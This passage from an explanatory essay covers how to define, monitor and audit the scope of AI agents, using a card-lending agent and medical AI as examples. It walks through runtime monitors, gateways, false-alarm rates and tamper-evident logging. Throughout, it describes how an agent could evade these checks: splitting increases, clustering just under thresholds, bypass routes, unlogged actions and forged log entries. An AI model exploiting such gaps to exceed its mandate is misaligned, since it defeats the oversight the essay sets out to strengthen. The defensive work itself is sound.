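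| The customer can afford the repayments | (3% of new limit + other monthly debt payments) ÷ monthly income ≤ 35% | Checkable through a proxy |
| There is no sign of financial difficulty | No test covers the whole condition | Needs judgement |

Even the conditions a machine can check involve choices. A customer may pay a day late because the lender's app was down, or skip a month under an agreed payment holiday. An engineer has to decide whether the code counts these as missed payments, and the committee may never hear of the decision. If the lender replaces a stolen card under a new account number, a customer of ten years may appear to have held the card for a week.

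A *proxy* is a recorded field that stands in for the fact of interest. The income flag shows that a person or program completed a check on a certain date, but not that the payslip was genuine or that the customer still has the job.

For example, a customer who has held the card since 2023 and always pays on time asks the agent in November 2026 to raise her limit from $4,000 to $5,800. The lender verified her income in March at $3,600 a month, and she pays $900 a month on other debts. Three percent of the new limit is $174, so her total repayments would be $1,074, or 29.8% of her income. She passes the first five tests. In the chat, though, she mentions that her employer cut her hours in the summer. If she now earns $2,700 a month, the same repayments would take 39.8% of her income, well over the affordability threshold.

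An employee who read the chat would probably treat the remark as a sign of financial difficulty. A program could search for particular signs, such as cash advances, payday loans or the words "cut my hours", and finding one would be good grounds for holding the increase. But the mandate requires that there be no sign of difficulty at all, and a search that finds nothing shows only that the signs on the program's list are absent.

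The lender could instead have a language model read every chat. This would catch more than a word list, but it would still be a proxy with an error rate. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 applicants are in difficulty, and that the model flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It flags 725 people, 240 of them correctly, and misses 60 who are in difficulty. The lender may accept that error rate, but for any one of the 9,275 applicants who weren't flagged, the record shows only that the model raised no flag.

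Nian and colleagues limit their scheme for checking records to *structural policies*, which are rules that a machine can check, such as one that requires approval before a tool call. A missing log field can make such a rule undecidable, but the financial-difficulty condition can stay undecidable even when every field is present, because the committee never specified what counts as a sign of difficulty. The lender needs either a person to judge each case or a narrower condition.

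An increase is out of scope if it fails any one condition, so a machine can often find a violation from a single field. It can't certify that an increase was within scope if any condition needs judgement. If the monitor returns "allow" after five calculations and a word search, an engineer's word list has replaced the committee's condition. The committee would do better to approve the word list, including its gaps, so that the monitor applies the scope the committee signed.

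### Hard cases

Suppose the committee does this, and the agent then learns that the customers who most readily accept more credit are those who pay only the minimum each month. None of them has missed a payment and all pass every test, so the lender extends the most credit to the people who repay most slowly. Every increase is within scope, but the result defeats the committee's purpose. An auditor should report this as a fault in the design of the mandate, because reporting that the agent broke its rules would send the engineers looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

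A clinician can lawfully go outside a written scope. *Off-label* use means using an approved product for a patient or condition that the approval doesn't cover, as when a doctor gives UpDoc to a 16-year-old with type 2 diabetes. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) reports that this is already widespread in children's medicine, where most devices and drugs lack specific authorization. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, federal device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The doctor's choice also doesn't by itself change the device's intended use. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bases intended use on the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling, and a firm's knowledge of off-label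 use is not enough on its own to show a new intent.

An auditor who finds the 16-year-old's record therefore has to specify whose scope she is checking it against. The use was outside the device's indications but within the doctor's legal authority, and the hospital may have a stricter policy. If an AI agent had enrolled the patient without a doctor's decision, the defence of legal authority would probably fail, because the statute protects practitioners. So the log needs to show who decided to enrol the patient.

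Several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden one, as with the agent that raised a single limit by $1,900 three times in a week. The definition covers this if the situation includes the account's history. The mandate would then cap total increases over the past 365 days at $2,000. A cap per calendar year would be weaker, because the agent could add $2,000 on 31 December and another $2,000 the next day. The lender also has to decide whether to add up increases by account, by customer or by household.

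A cap on each customer's credit limit does not cap the total. If the agent raises 40,000 limits by $1,500 each, customers can borrow another $60 million, and every increase may be within scope. Only a cap on the whole portfolio would prevent this. A medical chatbot can also move out of scope gradually, starting a chat with general information and ending it by directing the patient's treatment. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), proposes testing for this drift over many turns.

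A supplier can also move a system out of scope without telling anyone. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that a model's original provider may retrain it, changing a medical system's behaviour without any action by the deployer. If this happened to the lender, every later increase would be out of scope, even those the old model would also have made, because the committee's approval rested on tests of the old model. Noticing the update is harder than deciding how to treat it. If the lender's own software writes "M-0926" into each log entry, the entries will look the same before and after the update, so the lender needs an identifier from the provider that changes whenever the model does.

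A version includes more than the model. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, recommend a locked model version for each clinical release, with a record of the data and software behind it. They also recommend that laboratories reassess the system after a change to a threshold or input mapping, as well as after retraining. Changes to an agent's standing instructions should be treated the same way. Even a complete version record can miss some changes because, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the performance of generative devices may drift without any discrete modification.

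In the last hard case, someone rewrites the scope after the event. Suppose the agent raises a limit to $10,400 on 12 November. On 20 November the committee approves a new ceiling of $11,000, "effective 1 November". The new ceiling was not in force on the 12th, because nobody had approved it yet, so the increase remains a violation that the committee later accepted. To establish this, an auditor needs both the approval date and the effective date of every version of the mandate.

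A lender can also change how its mandate is applied without editing the text. If an engineer changes the test code to give customers three days' grace before a payment counts as missed, some of last month's violations will pass when the auditor repeats the test. The lender therefore has to keep old versions of the tests as well as of the mandate. A lender's internal mandate may have no copy outside the firm, whereas device makers have less room to rewrite a change control plan because FDA receives a copy and cites its title and version number in the authorization letter.

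### Reading scope by rules or by purpose

Some people would reject the verdict on the customers who pay only the minimum, arguing that the committee never approved that kind of lending, whatever its list permitted. Legal philosophers had a similar dispute in 1958 over a rule banning vehicles from a park. H. L. A. Hart held that such a rule has a settled core, which plainly covers a car, and a doubtful fringe. Lon Fuller replied that people can't apply even the core without considering what the rule is for, and gave the example of a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial.

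If scope is read as a list, the firm can know before acting whether an action is permitted, and two auditors with the same record should reach the same verdict. Neither auditor can reinterpret the committee's purpose after learning that the customer defaulted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for clear, objective criteria with worked examples in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Without them, it argues, makers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers will lack a common standard. The Chamber represents companies that FDA would regulate, but participants at the MHRA workshop, who included regulators and clinicians, also wanted more objective terms.

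People who interpret scope by its purpose can reply that no committee can foresee everything a capable agent might do, and that firms learn what a list leaves out. The Chamber itself warns that sharp category lines may lead makers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. At the lender, a cluster of increases at $1,990 would be a reason to suspect this. Regulators already look past wording in some cases. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction to a patient any less directive. Participants at the MHRA workshop likewise thought that what a product does should count for more than its maker's disclaimers.

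For automated decisions, it is better to let purpose narrow the scope but never widen it. An action must pass every rule, and a reviewer can still stop it if it would defeat the purpose. Nobody, especially the agent, may use the purpose to excuse an action that fails a rule. Otherwise the agent could conclude that a customer with one missed payment is still the kind of reliable person the committee had in mind. With this arrangement, a machine can still check the rules, and a person can handle some of what they don't cover.

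However, the monitor will block some sensible actions, and clinicians may not accept that. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, some respondents feared that holding clinicians to an AI tool's designed purpose would stifle innovation. Others said that the designed use is the one most likely to have been evaluated for safety. Participants at the MHRA workshop noted that patients who find a regulated tool too restrictive may turn to a general-purpose chatbot without such guardrails. A lender has less need for exceptions, because a customer who falls just outside the mandate can usually wait a day for an employee to review the case.

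## Checking scope while the system runs

A program can decide three of the six conditions in the card-limit mandate exactly, and a runtime monitor can test those three before an increase takes effect. The monitor has less information than an auditor because it must use only the events received so far, before it is known whether the customer will repay.

### A monitor as a state machine

The simplest monitor is a *state machine*, a program that keeps a short summary of the past (its state) and follows fixed rules for updating it. For one card account, the state needs three items: the total that the agent has added to the limit in the past 365 days without an employee's approval, whether a request is waiting for an employee, and whether the customer has missed a payment in the past 12 months. The rules are:

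- When the agent requests an increase, block it if the new limit would exceed $10,000 or the customer has missed a payment. Hold it if it would take the total above $2,000. Otherwise allow it and add the amount to the total.
- When an employee approves a held request, release it and leave the total alone, because the total counts only unapproved increases.
- When the card system reports a missed payment, mark the account for 12 months.

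Suppose a customer has held the card since 2023, can afford the repayments and starts with a limit of $4,000. Five events arrive in November:

| Event | Verdict | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov: agent requests $5,900 | Allow | Total $1,900 |
| 5 Nov: agent requests $7,800 | Pending | Total $1,900, one request waiting |
| 5 Nov: employee approves | Release | Total $1,900, nothing waiting |
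| 9 Nov: card system reports a missed payment | None needed | Total $1,900, payment missed |
| 10 Nov: agent requests $7,900 | Block | Unchanged |

The last request is for only $100 and would bring the total to exactly $2,000, so a monitor that checked only amounts would allow it. The request on 5 November is the split increase again, which a monitor can detect only from the running total.

Engineers can also write such rules as formulas and leave the bookkeeping to an existing program. For the original policy, in which any increase of more than $2,000 needed approval, the formula would be:

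□ ∀c. (large_increase(c) → ◆ approved(c))

The formula means that at every moment (□), for every call c, if c is a large increase then an approval of c has already occurred (◆). An auditor can read it without reading the monitor's code, and different monitors should give the same result. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of logic to check recorded runs of AI agents. When they ran one set of rules through three monitoring programs, all three flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks.

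The formula is exact, but someone has to decide which real events count as "approved". Kekatos and colleagues decided by searching tool names for keywords. An early version treated "ack" as a sign of approval, which matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. In a separate test, their keyword labels matched human ones for 47 of 54 tool names. A lender that labels its own card system's calls by hand should do better, but it has to find every call that can change a limit.

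### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the system. The monitor observes one run at a time, so the rule must apply to each run separately. It has no access to future events, so the rule must not let a later event undo a breach. It also has to act at a definite moment, so every breach must be detectable after a finite number of events. Rules that meet all three requirements are called *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. The $10,000 ceiling is a safety property because the first request for $10,001 breaches it, whatever happens later.

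A rule that every escalated case is eventually seen needs a deadline before a monitor or an auditor can report a breach. Without one, no finite log can show that the rule has been broken, because an employee could still open the case tomorrow, even if it has sat unopened for three years. The rule is therefore not a safety property. If it instead requires an employee to open every escalated case within 24 hours, a monitor with a clock can report a breach as soon as the deadline passes.

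The monitor still can't prevent that failure, because time keeps passing after it halts the agent. Schneider pointed this out, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues built it into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating the events a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In one of their examples, the system must answer each request within three units of time. The monitor can't enforce this rule, because it can't stop time from passing and blocking other actions won't produce the answer. It can enforce the rule in another example, that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure, because it can refuse the login.

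The lender can rewrite its deadline as an enforceable rule that the agent may not raise any limit while an escalated case has been waiting for more than 24 hours. The monitor can't make Ortiz open the case, but it can refuse increases until somebody does. A clinic should be more careful with this kind of rule. If unanswered renewal requests stopped all other renewals, patients could run out of tablets because one doctor was on holiday, so an alert to a second doctor would be safer.

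Some important rules fail Schneider's requirement that each run be judged by itself. Suppose the lender forbids its agent to let a customer's ethnicity influence the limit. A single run can't show a breach, because it doesn't show what the agent would have offered an otherwise identical customer of another ethnicity. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as never passing ethnicity to the agent, but a home address may carry some of the same information. The lender therefore also has to compare outcomes across groups of customers. Stricter rules may also forbid harmless runs, and Schneider notes the extreme case of a rule that forbids everything.

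Basin and colleagues mention later models in which a monitor can suppress actions or insert its own, instead of only halting the system. Such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The lender's "pending" verdict uses a limited form of this ability, since the monitor holds a call back and submits it later.

### Where to put the check

The lender could put the mandate in the model's instructions, in a gateway that checks each tool call, or in the card system that carries out the change.

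Instructions take the least work to set up, but they are the weakest option. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an agent an airline's written policy and customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a standard test. The agent ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Of its calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy under a strict reading of the clause about customer confirmation, and 36.8% did under a looser one. A gateway with rules derived from the same policy cut the violation rate from 66.3% to 2.6%. On a set of retail tasks, it cut the rate from 30.8% to 6.9%.

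The airline counts suggest that the gateway mostly blocked calls that violated the policy. Without it, the agent made 353 changes, of which 119 complied. With it, the agent made 116, of which 113 complied. A stronger model would probably follow the written policy more closely, but instructing a model, however strong, doesn't produce an independent verdict for the log.

| Where the check sits | What it can use | What it can miss |
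|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The whole conversation | Any action where the model misreads or ignores them |
| A gateway before each tool call | The request, earlier calls and any connected records | Actions by another route, advice given in conversation, changes after the check |
| The card or prescribing system | Its own records and every request that reaches it | Conditions on facts it doesn't store, and anything that never reaches it |

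A gateway may miss a route that its designers forgot, such as an old overnight job that also updates card limits. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to do the same thing, some of them hard to find, and that the monitor has to cover them all. The monitor also has to be isolated from the agent so that the agent cannot edit the monitor's rules or state.

In the clinic, the most dangerous action may involve no tool call. If the agent tells the patient to take two tablets a day until the new prescription arrives, a gateway that checks only tool calls won't detect the advice, and neither will the prescribing system. The prescribing system can reject an unlisted drug or a changed dose, but it can't detect that the patient mentioned dizziness in the chat.

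Facts can also change between the check and the action. In the invented log entry, the monitor assessed the increase at 14:03 and Ortiz approved it at 14:21. If the card system recorded a missed payment at 14:10, releasing the call based on the earlier verdict would break the mandate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines guards against this problem and measures how often they block harmless actions. Old information doesn't always make an action wrong. If the customer only bought a coffee at 14:10, the balance would have changed but every condition would still hold. The monitor should therefore test the conditions again on release, rather than refuse a request just because the account has changed.

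The lender also has to decide what happens when the monitor is down. Tallam recommends that no action proceed unless every applicable control confirms it. This rule suits changes to card limits, since a customer can wait. In the clinic, renewals should go to a clinician during an outage.

For a system that changes accounts or prescriptions, I would not rely on any one of these places.

The gateway can apply all the exact conditions, and the receiving system can keep its hard ceiling as a backstop. Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce all of their rules, so checks in series combine simply.

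### What recent systems measured

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for runtime rules. Each rule specifies an event, some conditions and a response. In the paper's banking example, the event is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute a predefined action or make the model reconsider its plan.

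The researchers tested the language on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars, but not on agents used in finance or healthcare. The rules stopped more than 90% of risky code and every hazardous household task, and they kept the car within the law in all eight driving scenarios. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the code and household agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results give little evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody has anticipated.

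The overhead figures in *Auditable Agents* come from a different system, Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of 6%.

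*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) addresses forgotten routes with a design in which a gateway allows or denies each action and only one component holds the credentials to change anything. That component must get a sealed receipt from a recorder before it makes a change. If nobody else obtains the credentials and the recorder is sound, every change has a record. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds, increasing the time for a simple task from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds.

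Rhodes and Kang also simulated 10,000 attempts to skip the gateway and 10,000 to alter the record, and their validator rejected every one. They acknowledge that this follows from the design, since a record without a gateway decision fails a test that requires one. The result shows that the code works as intended on a single computer, but not how often a real bank would leak a credential. The system also can't check whether the approved limits were sensible.

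An auditor can also rerun an exact check afterwards. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applied one such check to 2,975 tool calls, both in a simulation of live use and on the completed records, and the decisions were identical for every call. An auditor who reruns November's checks from a full log should therefore get the original verdicts.

With delays this short, the main drawback of monitoring is that it can refuse legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, such as "a payment needs an earlier approval", to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which outsiders plant instructions in material the agent reads. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The payment rule flagged every payment because the user in these recordings speaks only once, at the start, so no approval could appear.

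A narrower rule flagged only payments to accounts that hadn't appeared in the customer's earlier account data. Compared with the general payment rule alone, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but pooled runs from many models confirmed the drop in false alarms.

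A faulty rule can also stop the whole service. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules. It converted "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the lookups needed for authentication. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults like this. Even a sound rule can block legitimate work. In a banking test, their gateway blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

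But blocking can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks on requests and database contents can prevent early mistakes that would make a task impossible to complete. According to Yu and colleagues, four handwritten checks raised one small model's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42%.

### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

The timing of checks mattered in stock trading before AI agents existed. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market. These include erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The checks must come first because an order can execute almost at once, and the broker then owns whatever it bought.

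The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes inadequate controls at Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In July 2012, it was installing new software on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one server. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

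Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought for each order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the function. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 ordinary customer orders and kept sending smaller orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million.

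Knight checked orders mostly before they reached the router. The 212 orders were ordinary, so those checks had no grounds for stopping them. The firm had no check comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. "Never buy more shares than the customer ordered" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it with only one counter per order.

Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the system sending orders. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new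 software from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls a year earlier by listing the existing ones and confirming they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

A lender with an AI agent could make the same mistake. If its gateway approves a $1,500 increase and a faulty connection to the card system then submits it twice, the customer gets a $3,000 increase, but the gateway's log shows only one proper approval. The last check has to come after every component that can alter or repeat an action.

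### Checks that estimate

A monitor has to calculate a score and compare it with a threshold, rather than rely on a counter, to check whether an X-ray resembles the images used to test a device or whether a chat shows signs of financial difficulty.

In medical imaging, a detector of unfamiliar inputs can run alongside the diagnostic model. One common method flags an image if the model gives no diagnosis a high probability. Another measures how far the image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass and 5% are wrongly flagged, then report how many unfamiliar images also pass. That number depends heavily on the test images, because a photograph of a cat is much easier to detect than an X-ray from a slightly different scanner.

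A detector that flags unfamiliar images can also miss patients who are out of scope and flag patients who are in scope. If a device is approved only for adults, the detector may miss a 17-year-old's chest X-ray because it looks like an adult's, and may flag an adult's because it shows a rare implant. A hospital should check age from the date of birth and use the detector for problems that no data field records, such as a badly exposed image.

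Some harm is visible only in the meaning of the text, so a firm can ask a language model to judge whether text and actions fit the approved scope. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules to R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as leaked private details or bad advice, which a rule about the order of tool calls can't recognise.

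The timing of a language-model judge matters as much as its accuracy. *VIGIL* (2026) compares runtime monitors with a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6, which needs the whole record of a run and so can find a violation but can't prevent it. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a different system, in which a model reads the conversation before each change, and found that this system made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. They also note that the original system's developers saw its quality fall when they replaced the judging model, so the log should record the judge's version as well as the agent's.

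### Five hundred false alarms

A detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of proper decisions sounds accurate. Suppose the lender applies it to 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are out of scope. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Within scope | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

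Only about one flag in 54 is a real violation. At five minutes per flag, an employee would spend 42 hours to find nine or ten out-of-scope decisions. The detector is still informative, since the chance that a decision is out of scope falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000 if it isn't flagged. But a firm that automatically blocked every flagged request would turn away about 500 customers who qualified.

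Most flags would be false alarms because proper decisions far outnumber violations. For half the flags to be correct, the lender would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The 9,990 proper decisions would produce about 120 false alarms at the 1.2% rate that Aegis achieved on harmless calls, and more than 2,900 at the 29.3% rate that Kekatos and colleagues measured across all harmless AgentDojo runs.

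For the same reason, a high *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, may not hold outside the laboratory. In one of the AgentSpec tests, a household robot's rules, written by a language model, caught 71% of hazards with a precision of 95.6%. If half the test cases were hazardous, the rules wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the safe ones. At the same error rates, their precision would be about 2% if only one case in 1,000 were hazardous.

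A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors with these error rates made errors independently and the lender reviewed only the decisions that both flagged, it would get about 25 false alarms and still catch nine of the ten violations. Two language models checking the same chat are unlikely to err independently, though, because the same ambiguous remark may cause both to make a mistake.

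The total number of flags can also reveal a problem that no single flag establishes. Suppose a faulty update puts 500 of the next 10,000 decisions out of scope. The detector would flag about 950 decisions instead of 509, and half of those flags would be correct. The lender should investigate such a jump before reviewing individual cases.

### What "no violations logged" means

If the mandate exists only in the model's instructions, an empty violation log means nothing, because no separate program was checking.

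If an exact monitor raises no alarm, no event it checked broke a rule that engineers had coded. This is strong evidence that the system stayed within the $10,000 ceiling if every limit change passes through the monitor, but it is not evidence about financial difficulty unless someone wrote a test for that. The auditor also has to know how the monitor treats missing information. The AgentDojo rules treated an unrecorded approval as no approval and triggered an alarm, but another monitor might let the action through and log nothing.

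When a monitor blocks actions, the completed increases can show no violations even if the monitor has stopped hundreds of bad requests. Only the refused attempts show how often the agent tries to exceed its authority. For rules with deadlines, the auditor should also look at cases still open when the log ends, because an escalation that is 23 hours old hasn't broken a 24-hour rule but could still break it.

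An empty log may also mean that the monitor was off, as it was for three weeks in March in the earlier example. "No violations in 41,200 checks" is therefore more useful than "no violations", particularly if the card system also recorded 41,200 requests. The lender can also submit a forbidden request on a test account every day. If the log doesn't show that the request was blocked, the monitor has probably failed.

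An empty log from a statistical detector is suspicious. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of proper decisions and its errors are independent, the chance of no flags in 100 decisions is about 0.6%. After 10,000 decisions without a flag, the auditor should assume that someone has changed the threshold or that the detector isn't running.

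## Whether the record is genuine and complete

An auditor learns what a monitor did from its log, but the lender's own engineers usually run the computer that stores it. Before relying on the log, she needs to know whether anyone has altered it (*integrity*) and whether any events are missing (*completeness*).

A log can have both properties and still contain entries that were false from the start. If a colleague used Ortiz's login to approve the $6,500 limit, the log would preserve the wrong name. Cryptography gives strong evidence that a log hasn't been altered, but much less evidence that it is complete or was true when written.

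Nian and colleagues also measure *coverage* separately from *fidelity*. Coverage is whether an action appears in the log at all, and fidelity is whether its entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. A log that records a database query but omits the question and the answer has full coverage and poor fidelity.

### Three entries in a hash chain

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

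In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is the credit card decision as three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
no.  content                               previous  own hash
1    14:03 propose $4,000 to $6,500        0000      7c1e
2    14:21 J. Ortiz approves               7c1e      b94a
3    14:21 card system sets $6,500         b94a      20f8
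```

The system computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose someone changes "J. Ortiz" to "M. Chen" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 becomes e3d7, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, b94a, so the two no longer match.

A careful forger would then write e3d7 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, say to 51bc. The forger can repeat this for each later entry, producing a consistent chain with a false name in it. The auditor can detect this only if she has a copy of the final hash from before the edit, 20f8.

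The last entry is even easier to alter undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the final event. They left the later hashes unchanged, so a forger who recomputed those hashes would have hidden more of the edits.

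### Finding one entry among a million

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor must recompute every hash from that entry to a hash she already trusts. A *Merkle tree* shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the system hashes each entry, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's together. It then hashes those two results together to get a single *root*.

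To prove that C is in the log, the lender gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the root she holds. For a log of four entries, she needs two hashes from the lender. Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Starting from one entry, twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

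Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared the two methods for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was present might take 800 megabytes with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. They also showed how to prove efficiently that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged. Without this second proof, a firm could give two auditors valid roots for two different histories.

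Neither proof helps unless someone requests it. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log's operator who knows no one will check a new entry can alter it without being caught. A lender that buys "tamper-evident logging" therefore also needs someone to collect the roots and demand proofs.

### Signatures, witnesses and write-once storage

A *digital signature* on a root shows that someone with a particular secret key signed that version of the log. If the lender holds the key, the lender can rewrite the log and sign it again, and so can an intruder who steals the key.

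*Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (Bellare and Yee, 1997) describes a way to protect earlier entries from an intruder. The computer regularly derives a new key from the old one by a calculation that nobody can reverse, then destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds Thursday's key but can't work out Wednesday's, so can't forge Wednesday's entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also stops the intruder from reading earlier entries. With either method, the intruder can still write false entries from Thursday onwards. Neither method protects against a lender that was dishonest from the beginning and kept a copy of the first key.

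An outside *witness* guards against a dishonest lender rewriting its records. Each hour, the lender sends the latest root to the witness, which may be its external auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. If the lender later rewrites its files, they will no longer match the witness's copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating ten alternative, internally consistent versions of a log. They detected none of them by checking the log alone, but all ten by comparing them with roots published on a blockchain.

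Publishing a root to a blockchain for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain, at the fees and exchange rate they assumed. They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. A lender and its supervisor can agree on one, so a timestamping service should be enough for them. With either method, the lender can still rewrite anything logged since the last root. At one event per second, a root for every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of log entries open to rewriting.

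Write-once storage prevents changes to a log, while a hash only reveals them. The storage also keeps the log's content, which can't be restored from a witness's 32-byte root if the log is deleted. But some products enforce the restriction only in software, and an administrator with physical access to the disks may be able to bypass it. A lender with important records should use both write-once storage and a witness.

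With these measures, an auditor can establish that the log has not changed since the witness received the root. If the agent wrote a false report at 14:03 and the witness received the root at 14:05, the auditor can prove only that the false report has not changed since 14:05.

### Between the decision and the disk

When a program saves a record, the operating system usually keeps it in memory briefly before writing it to disk. Suppose the monitor allows a credit limit increase and the card system makes it, but the monitor's computer loses power before the record reaches the disk. The customer then has a higher limit and the log has no entry for it, even though nobody tampered with the log.

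Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what it costs to close this gap. The prototype checks a request against a policy and returns a signed receipt for the decision. The receipt states whether the computer had confirmed that the record was on disk. The following results are for an Apple M4 Pro processor with four requests in progress at a time:

| What the caller waits for | Median delay | Decisions per second |
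|---|---|---|
| The policy check alone, with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1.7 million |
| A signed record, not yet confirmed on disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| A signed record confirmed on disk | 16 ms | 244 |

Confirmation made the process more than 100 times slower. Handling more requests at once didn't help, because the records had to enter the log in a single order. The rate stayed near 243 a second with one, four or eight requests in progress, while the median delay rose from 4 to 32 milliseconds.

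The lender could easily accept this rate, since 244 decisions a second is 21 million a day. A large broker might not, since Knight Capital made roughly 1,500 trades a second during its 45-minute trading failure. A firm that busy could write many records to disk in one operation, but each decision would then have to wait for its batch to be written.

The customer or the card system can keep the receipt and later demand the matching record. If the lender can't produce it, the receipt is evidence that a record has gone missing. But the prototype doesn't verify the model name or the time that the calling program supplies, so a receipt may certify a record that lists the wrong model version. The prototype also can't detect that someone has replaced the whole log with an older valid copy, unless a witness or a receipt holder has evidence of the later entries.

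The log may also show a change that never happened if the monitor records an approved increase and the computer crashes before carrying it out. The lender should therefore write one entry before the action and another after the card system responds. An auditor who finds the first entry without the second then knows to check the account.

### Events that nobody logged

Checking a log's hash chain does not reveal events that were never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by showing that an omitted action changes none of the entries the firm submits, so their signatures and hashes all remain valid. It also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain kept by the software running the agent exposed none and a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

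A claim of good behaviour is easier to refute than to support. A firm can show that an agent exceeded its scope with one authentic record of a forbidden action and a full list of what the agent was permitted to do. To show that the agent never exceeded its scope, the firm needs independent records that would have captured any violation.

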